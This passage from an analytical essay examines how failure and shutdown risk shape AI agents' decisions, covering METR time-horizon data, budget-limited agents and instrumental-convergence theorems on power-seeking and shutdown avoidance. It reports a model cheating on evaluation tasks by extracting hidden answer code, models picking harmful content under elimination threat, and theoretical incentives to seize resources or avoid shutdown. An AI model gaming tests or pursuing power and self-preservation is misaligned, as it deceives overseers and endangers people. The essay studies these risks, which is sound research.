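Raising the hazard from 10% to 40% makes the agent less likely to get the resource. The agent still tries, but three and a half years earlier and with much less preparation. The chance that it makes an attempt and fails rises from 19% to 30%. If failed attempts do damage, such as starting a fight or wrecking a mine, a greater hazard can leave everyone else worse off too.

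A penalty for failure has the opposite effect. If the agent loses as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, the best time to act is later by ln(2)/a, or about 3.5 years, whatever the hazard. At a hazard of 40%, the agent then prepares for 5.5 years, which raises its attempt's chance of success from 33% to 67%.

In Saklakov's model, the attempt always succeeds and its cost never changes, so the agent acts immediately or not at all. Saklakov notes that waiting could make sense if the agent's chances improved with time, as they do in the table. He adds that an agent that expects people to shut it down soon faces a higher p, which strengthens its reason to act.

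The agent also has to decide whether an attempt is worth making, since it could lose its income. Suppose the earlier agent, which earns 10 units a year at a 10% hazard, would halve the hazard if it succeeded but lose its income if it failed. Not trying is worth 100 units and success is worth 200, so the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If its hazard were 40% and success would still lower it to 5%, not trying would be worth only 25 units, and a 12.5% chance would be enough.

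The source of the hazard also matters here. If 30 percentage points of the 40% hazard would remain after a success, success would be worth only 28.6 units, and the agent would need at least an 87.5% chance of success to justify the attempt. A gamble with a low chance of success can therefore be worthwhile only if success would remove much of the danger.

### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

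An agent's own results can also determine whether it survives. A trader who runs out of money has to stop trading, and an animal that finds too little food starves. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that starts with a budget b and has a limited number of rounds. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the resulting gain or loss R is added to its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more.

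The agent simply tries to earn as much as possible on average, so it has no built-in attitude to risk. But it cannot lose more than it has. A loss of 100 costs an agent with a budget of 10 only 10 units, and someone else bears the rest. The value of an action is therefore

E[max(−b, R)] + E[value of the remaining rounds],

where the second term is zero if the agent has run out. The limit on losses in the first term makes dangerous actions look better than they are, which encourages recklessness. The second term encourages caution, because an agent that runs out loses all its later earnings.

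The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. If the goodwill runs out, the user ends the conversation. A satisfied user adds 10 units and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant has three possible actions:

- It can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral and gains 1 unit.
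- It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of satisfying the user and a 10% chance of leaving them dissatisfied. The average gain is 0.9·10 − 0.1·20 = 7.
- It can give an extremely detailed answer, which has a 95% chance of satisfying the user and a 5% chance of leaving them very dissatisfied. The average gain is 0.95·10 − 0.05·100 = 4.5.

The moderate answer is best on average. But suppose the assistant has 10 units of goodwill and only one round left. Either kind of bad reaction can now take away at most 10 units, so the moderate answer is worth 0.9·10 − 0.1·10 = 8 and the extreme answer is worth 0.95·10 − 0.05·10 = 9. The assistant gives the extreme answer, although it is the worse choice for the user when the full loss from a bad reaction is counted. The table shows the same last round with other goodwill budgets.

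| Budget | Ask for detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The assistant is reckless in the last round whenever it has less than 50 units. With more than that, it prefers the moderate answer because it has enough to lose.

With many rounds to go, a small budget has the opposite effect. Let F be the value of being able to continue, and assume for simplicity that it does not depend on how much goodwill is left. At a budget of 10, asking for detail is worth 1 + F, because it is safe. The extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95·F. Asking is better if F exceeds 160 units, which is about 23 rounds' earnings at 7 units each. But F does depend on the budget, since a successful extreme answer leaves the assistant with 20 units and asking leaves it with 11. This makes the extreme answer more attractive, and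 in the paper's calculations the assistant gives it up only once the number of rounds reaches somewhere between 100 and 200. With that many rounds, it asks harmless questions until it has built up enough goodwill to give useful answers.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best average outcome. An agent close to ruin becomes cautious if it has a long future and reckless if it has a short one. The agent has the same goal in all three cases, although an observer might think its attitude to risk had changed.

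Punishing the worst outcome more severely may not help, because an assistant with 10 units of goodwill loses only 10 whether the penalty for a very dissatisfied user is 100 units or 1,000. Rewarding the safe action does work, as long as that action never leads to the bad outcome. In the last round, an extra 8 units for a neutral reaction would make asking for detail as good as the extreme answer. The problem arises only if the agent can't lose more than its budget. A designer who sets the reward directly could count the full loss of 100, even if the conversation ends, and the extreme answer would again be worth 4.5.

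A small test suggests that some language models can work out such incentives. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five models a budget of $1 and a choice of two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. Over three rounds, starting with gold leads to an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds, always choosing silver ends with $11, about $1 more than starting with gold. All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models designed to reason at length chose gold when told to think as much as they needed and silver when told to think little. The other two chose silver. The researchers do not present these results as statistical evidence. Because the instructions told the models to maximize expected returns, the test measured whether they could solve the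 problem.

Agents have shown both kinds of behaviour in simulations with more realistic tasks. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to fetch treasure from the north of a simulated world. Nearly all went straight there when the route was safe, but when a poisonous area lay in the way, agents hesitated at its edge or moved away. The paper attributes this to a survival instinct, but some of the caution may have served the task, because a dead agent can't bring back treasure.

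In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that language models under threat behaved in a way closer to recklessness. Ten models chose internet memes to post in a simulated market, where harmful memes often earned the most but moderators removed about 30% of them. When the models faced elimination for missing a financial target, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. They did so from the first round, before any losses. The version with the elimination rule also had a different target and different wording, but Sakib and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the rule.

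Another result casts doubt on whether the models were protecting themselves. When three of them advised a client instead of investing for themselves, the rate at which they chose harmful memes rose by another 9.1 points.

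## How fast do AI agents' chances fall as tasks get longer, and do they allow for it?

An AI agent can lose a payoff by making a mistake partway through a long task and never correcting it, even if no one attacks it or switches it off. Researchers have measured this risk on a couple of hundred tasks, and their results look at first like a hazard rate for real AI agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

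METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR updates the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

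METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, although for some tasks METR has to rely on estimates. An agent then attempts each task about six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different lengths:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

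### From a horizon to a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed. If a sixteen-hour task consists of two eight-hour tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

In Ord's model, the agent faces a constant hazard for every minute that a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

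S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), with λ = ln(2)/h.

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The table applies this formula to three Anthropic models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 50% | 6.3% | 0.0015% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 88% | 59% | 12.5% |
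| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 94% | 79% | 40% |

METR (2026) published the first two horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Its figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is not directly comparable with them, because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used a single method to estimate horizons of 294 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 664 minutes, or about 11 hours, for Opus 4.6. With these half-lives, their chances of completing a 16-hour task would be 10% and 37%.

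### Does a constant hazard fit the data?

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 50% horizon, h, also determines its horizon at any other success rate. The agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so its 80% horizon should be 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the measurements were.

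Later models fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

With METR's curve the ratio is 4^(−1/β), so it can also be calculated from Zhao's estimates of the slope β for the leading models on both sets of tasks. All fifteen ratios lie between 0.10 and 0.29, below the predicted 0.32. Individual ratios are unreliable, though. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, Zhao's slope gives 0.25, nearly three times the ratio from METR's own figures.

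People depart from a constant hazard even further. In METR's data, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives of an hour and a half. Ord mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, so the gap is much larger than he says.

Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted the Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton takes the lower human k as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors as they work, but warns that the estimates rest on limited data.

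This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 0.09 times its 50% horizon. With k at 0.6, the ratio should be 0.15, and a ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord suspects the mismatch is due to noise.

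The choice of curve matters most for tasks far from the agent's horizon. The next table shows the chance of completing a 16-hour task under three curves with the same 50% horizon. The logistic slope of 0.8 is Zhao's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks.

| 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| 320 minutes | 12.5% | 26% | 29% |
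| 12 hours | 40% | 44% | 44% |

At a 12-hour horizon the three nearly agree. At 60 minutes, the logistic chance is more than six thousand times the constant-hazard one.

The curves also differ at high success rates. For an agent with a 320-minute horizon, the longest task it could complete 99% of the time would take a human 4.6 minutes under a constant hazard, about a minute under the logistic curve and 17 seconds under the Weibull curve. The data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks, all very short.

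### Falling hazards or different tasks?

Even a perfectly measured curve of success against task length would not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 0.05 per human-hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1. The agent completes 66% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 4% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 34%. The hazard seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Sozou's agent had a declining discount rate for the same reason.

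Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay, but his revised view does not address it.

Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would have given the same result on only 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Under a constant hazard per human-minute, the 30-minute tasks would carry fifteen times the risk.

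Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β of at most 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 could also come from tasks whose hazards are each falling, constant or rising. We therefore can't tell from Hamilton's estimates, including the one for people, how the hazard changes during a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Suppose an agent completes a task of length t and difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z·t^k). If its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds twice is

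exp(−2Z·t^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)^k).

An agent is thus exactly as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the factor is 2, as in Ord's example of Monday and Tuesday. The factor is larger if the hazard falls over time and smaller if it rises. The equivalence still holds after averaging over tasks of different difficulty, if Z has the same distribution among short tasks as among long ones.

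In METR's data, the typical factor for the leading models was about 1.3 on the original tasks and 1.4 on the newer ones. A factor below 2 suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. No model's 95% confidence interval was entirely above 2, which would indicate a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is less secure. On the newer tasks, nine of the ten leading models had confidence intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. Attempts made together may also share a fault, such as a broken server, which would make their results too similar and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. Comparing attempts from separate batches reduces this problem, and those comparisons pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models on the original tasks and for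 three of the five that Zhao could test on the newer ones.

Zhao also has to assume that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a four-hour one. If it doesn't, the results may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and says that a human then checked the work. Readers can easily verify the formula above, but not the assumptions behind the estimates. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

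An agent can estimate its chance of completing a task on the first attempt from the task's length alone, but to judge whether retrying would help, it also needs to know why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose it has a 40% chance of completing a 16-hour task and can tell when it has failed. If each attempt fails independently, it has a 78% chance of succeeding within three attempts. But if it can always complete 40% of such tasks and never the rest, its chance stays at 40% however many times it tries.

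### The latest measurements

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models reliably. In January 2026, METR said that the newest models failed at relatively few of them. In May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. With METR's standard agent software, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

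On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

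Success rates in ordinary work also look lower than METR's horizons suggest. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks its staff had given to agents.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so the latest figure for the longer tasks would be about 21% instead of 35%. Differences between tasks may again explain the gap. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

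Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from such data that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can handle in practice. He is probably right that a benchmark horizon doesn't transfer directly to a workplace, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. But the company data come from a changing selection of tasks, so they are a poor measure of how fast the agents have improved.

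### Human hours are not calendar time

A 12-hour horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can run before it breaks down. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Treating the 12 hours as a half-life in calendar time would wrongly give Opus 4.6 a 0.006% chance of lasting a week.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the agent could solve them in any order and an error in one would not affect the others.

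The two deposits show how this risk differs from one that grows with waiting. Suppose the near deposit of 100 units requires 5 hours of skilled human work and the far deposit of 1,000 requires 40, and nothing else can go wrong. With a constant hazard per human-hour, an agent with a 12-hour half-life values them at 74.9 and 99.2 units and chooses the far one. An agent with a half-life of 320 minutes values them at 52.2 and 5.5 and chooses the near one. The choice changes at a half-life of

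35·ln(2)/ln(10) = 10.5 hours,

where 35 is the difference in hours of work. The dates of the payoffs do not matter. If the far deposit took a century to pay out but still needed only 40 hours of work, both agents would choose as before.

Any hazard during the wait adds to this risk. With a 10% chance each year of losing the payoff, the agent with the 12-hour half-life would value the near deposit at 67.8 units and the far one at 13.4, so it too would choose the near one.

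Failing a benchmark task does not destroy an agent or stop it from working. METR's results don't measure how likely an operator is to shut an agent down, or how likely a rival is to take what it has produced. As agents improve, they become less likely to fail at a given piece of work, but the risks of shutdown or seizure may stay the same, or even rise if people trust a more capable agent less.

### Do agents allow for their own failures?

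An agent needs a reasonable estimate of its own reliability to choose well between the deposits. If the agent with the 320-minute half-life believed its half-life was 12 hours, it would choose the far deposit and expect 99.2 units. On average it would get 5.5, about a tenth of what it would have got from the near deposit.

METR's measurements cannot show whether agents make this mistake, because METR assigns every task and the agent never chooses between a small, easy job and a large, difficult one. A suitable test would let agents accept or decline tasks with known stakes, ask them beforehand how likely they are to succeed, and compare their estimates with the results. In the coin games of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, some models worked out the better choice, but the instructions gave them the odds, and nobody gives an agent the odds that it will fail at a task.

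There are some indirect reasons to doubt that agents allow for their falling chances of success. OpenAI's researchers say that AI is still worse than they are at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. An agent that can't reliably judge finished work will have trouble recognizing its failures, and so learning how often it fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is harder to interpret. It may have cheated because it expected an honest attempt to fail, or only because it had learned that cheating earns a high score.

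An agent's patience is easier to test than its self-knowledge. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. A language model could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end and receive two. They ran eight models 84,540 times under different instructions.

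Nothing in this game could take the reward away. Even a model that predicted it would give in later had nothing to gain by claiming early, because it would still get one marshmallow when it gave in. Claiming early therefore cannot have been a precaution against risk, unless the model treated the rules as unreliable.

The models claimed early in about one run in six. An agent with a constant discount rate should claim at the start only if its rate is above ln(2)/20, or 3.5% per step. With three steps left, the rate would have to be above ln(2)/3, or 23%. An agent with a constant rate that waits at the first step should therefore keep waiting, since the remaining delay only gets shorter. But just under two-thirds of the early claims came after the first minute, from models that had already waited. The models' output is partly random, so a small chance of claiming at each step may explain some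 of these later claims.

The results also varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 of the claims that the researchers classified, and GPT-4o-mini for only 15.

Telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of claiming at each step by 8.65. If the adult role had a 1% chance of claiming at each step, the child role would have about an 8% chance, and the chance of waiting to the end would be 82% for the adult and 19% for the child. Letting a model see what others were doing made almost no difference, and requiring it to question itself before each choice raised the odds of claiming by about 10%. Because the assigned role changes the model's choices this much, it is hard to treat them as showing the model's own rate of time preference.

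The models' stated reasons were an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Models in the role of a child explained 54% of their claims by impulse or craving, while those in the role of an elderly person explained 64% of theirs by weighing costs and benefits. Yet models in both roles were much more likely to claim early than those in the adult role. Models often cited fatigue when they claimed late, although programs do not get tired. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how people write about self-control, or that the task invited such explanations.

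Few of the explanations contradicted themselves by arguing for both waiting and claiming. The share rose from 0.4% among those with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" and "however", to 1.9% among those with the most. The researchers take this as a warning against trusting elaborate reasoning. But the correlation is very weak, and they examined only explanations from models that gave in, so the result does not show that models that reason more are less patient.

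None of the eight models was among the most capable of 2026. The researchers also never varied the chance that the second marshmallow would arrive. Celeste Kidd and colleagues studied the effect of reliability on children in 2013, and found that how long a child waits depends partly on how reliable the child thinks their surroundings are.

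## What does this imply for AI agents with long-term goals?

An agent with a goal in the distant future usually has reason to gather resources and keep operating until then. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals looked harmless. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because a system will have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

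The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. A machine that wants to count the grains of sand on an island and one that wants to calculate decimal places of pi could both do more if they lasted longer, so each has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system will not necessarily have more acceptable aims.

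The concern is that AI agents with long-term goals may seek resources that people also need. Whether a useful resource is worth pursuing depends partly on how likely the agent is to fail before it can use it.

### A model in which nothing can go wrong

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions that can each be in various states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one, which can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent judges a plan by adding up the values it places on each region's final state. It may care a great deal about some regions and not at all about others.

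Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in one region that brings in new resources and eventually replaces any it uses up. Building solar panels is an example because it takes energy that the panels later make up for. They prove that if an agent doesn't care about a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

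"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of a universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. Changing a bit takes one unit of energy, which the agent can get by permanently scrambling another bit. If the agent doesn't care about one region, and there are enough zeros to change in the others, it scrambles all the bits in that region or all but one. If it does care about the region, it sets some of the bits to 1 and may scramble the rest. Either way it changes the region, which is bad for anyone living there who wants to use it differently.

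In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, every action has a known result, and the agent cannot break down or lose its resources to someone else. Delay does not matter either, since only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop. A region a thousand steps away is therefore as attractive as one next door. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can represent the agent's death only crudely.

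Now suppose the agent survives each step with probability q. Exploiting a region d steps away costs c at the start and yields Y if the agent is still working when it gets there. A risk-neutral agent with no pure time preference should take the region only if

q^d·Y > c, or d < ln(Y/c)/(−ln q).

| Chance of surviving each step | Reach if the yield is 10 times the cost | Reach if the yield is 1,000 times the cost |
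|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 65 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,301 steps | 6,904 steps |

Making the yield a hundred times larger only triples the agent's reach, while cutting the risk per step to a tenth increases it about tenfold. A fragile agent would leave most of the universe alone, but it would stop doing so if it became more reliable.

The risk of failure can also make a worthwhile investment a losing one. Suppose solar panels take 100 units of energy to build and return 5 units a year for forty years. If nothing can go wrong, they return 200 units. With a 3% annual risk of losing them, the average return falls to 115 units. At 5% it falls to 84, less than the energy needed to build them, so the agent should not build them.

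Risk also changes the order of the agent's actions. Suppose one region holds 100 zeros the agent wants to turn into ones, and another holds 100 bits it doesn't care about. At each step it can burn one bit in the second region for a unit of energy and spend one unit to change a zero in the first. If nothing can go wrong, the agent may as well burn all 100 bits before using any of the energy. With a 1% risk of destruction per step, that plan produces 23 ones on average, whereas spending each unit of energy on the following step produces 62. The agent still burns all the bits it doesn't care about, but it stockpiles less energy.

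A small concern for a region also counts for more when the future is risky. Suppose an agent would lose 3 units of value by stripping a region, but doing so would let it gain 10 units elsewhere. Without risk, the agent strips the region. If the gain comes twenty years later and the agent faces a 10% annual hazard, the gain is worth only 1.4 units today. That is less than the immediate and certain loss of 3 units, so the agent leaves the region alone.

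The risk of failure lowers the value of distant resources, but it doesn't protect nearby ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent could take resources from both Earth and space, in reply to writers who have suggested that AI systems would ignore the Earth because space contains so much more energy. They point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Risk strengthens their argument, because a system built on Earth is much closer to the biosphere than to the asteroid belt.

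### Power and the discount factor

Later theorems concern agents that discount. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version of their model, in which the power of a state s at discount factor γ is

((1−γ)/γ)·E[V*(s) − R(s)].

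V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 0.5. An agent in a hall with nine rooms can move into the best room and stay there. The highest of nine such rewards averages 0.9, which is the power of the hall. Both figures are the same at every γ.

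Turner and colleagues prove two results for 0 ≤ γ < 1. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. Under similar conditions, a move that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that if we swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the state with more options as favour the other.

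The words "at least" leave room for discounting to matter a great deal. Suppose the agent can either switch itself off or walk down a corridor to the hall. The corridor has d sections, each with its own random reward, and the agent can't turn back. It walks if the discounted average of the rewards on that route is higher than the reward for being off. The chance of this is

0.5 + 0.4·γ^d.

| γ | Chance of walking if the corridor has 1 section | Chance of walking if it has 20 sections |
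|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 89% |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the hall attracts the agent strongly when the agent is close to it, but very weakly from twenty steps away. An agent with a γ of 0 considers only the next state, so it is as likely to switch itself off as to walk.

An agent that accumulates resources has to accept whatever rewards it gets in the meantime for the sake of better ones later, and only a patient agent would do that for long. This may be why Turner and colleagues, when they discuss the real world, conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Their claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown likewise applies to agents that maximize average reward without discounting.

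A risk of shutdown has the same effect as a lower γ. If the agent stays on with probability q at each step, its chance of walking becomes 0.5 + 0.4·(γq)^d. An agent with no pure time preference and a 10% risk of shutdown per step is only 55% likely to set out for a hall twenty steps away. If it could first remove the risk without giving anything up, it would be 90% likely to set out. The conjecture about distant resources therefore depends on how safe the agent is or can make itself.

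### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim would establish an existential threat, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

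He objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly concern whether an agent will avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an agent will try to take over. Power in their sense is a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent could use it to save whales.

Thorstad also considers replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there. With 99 states in Dreamland, nine rooms in the hall, random rewards and a γ close to 1, the best state is in Dreamland 92% of the time. If agents would do this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But agents might instead notice that Dreamland's states are much alike, in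 which case counting states is also a poor way to predict how they would respond to shutdown.

Thorstad's final objection is that swapping an agent's rewards around tells us little about the agent that training produces. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of crimes available doesn't make the choice to help a matter of luck. He expects advanced systems to learn human values well enough that their good behaviour wouldn't be a matter of luck either. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said that it would not give people tumours to speed up its research.

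The general point about training seems right, but that example is weak evidence. It shows that the model could say what people would object to, which is easier than acting accordingly when cheating brings a higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating on METR's tasks suggests that a model can say what people would object to and still do it, though cheating on a programming test is very far from disempowering humanity.

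In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives more attention to the chance of failure. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Advocates of instrumental convergence sometimes say that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain power. Gallow points out that this could mean only that power would be useful once the agent had it.

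He then works out what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats the value that the agent places on each possible world as a random draw from the same normal distribution. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has a standard deviation proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …).

Suppose the value an agent places on each possible world is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The expected value of an act then has a standard deviation of 1 if its result is certain, but only 0.32 if it could lead to any of ten worlds with equal probability, because good and bad worlds average out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the agent's best option, and also more likely to be its worst. An agent choosing between one certain act and two of these ten-world acts picks the certain one 43% of the time and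 each of the others 28% of the time. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance.

The bias differs from a hazard, which lowers the value of a distant resource only for an agent that wants it. The bias need not make agents avoid long shots at power. A plan with a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of one particular failure leaves little to chance in Gallow's sense, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and an agent with random desires might enjoy the failure.

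Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing allows more later choices, an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play, other things being equal. Gallow concludes that such biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

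Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that they will. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation extends that range in every direction relative to another, almost any agent that maximizes expected utility will prefer it and accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

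But most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth prefers the first situation, because it can guarantee a good result. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%.

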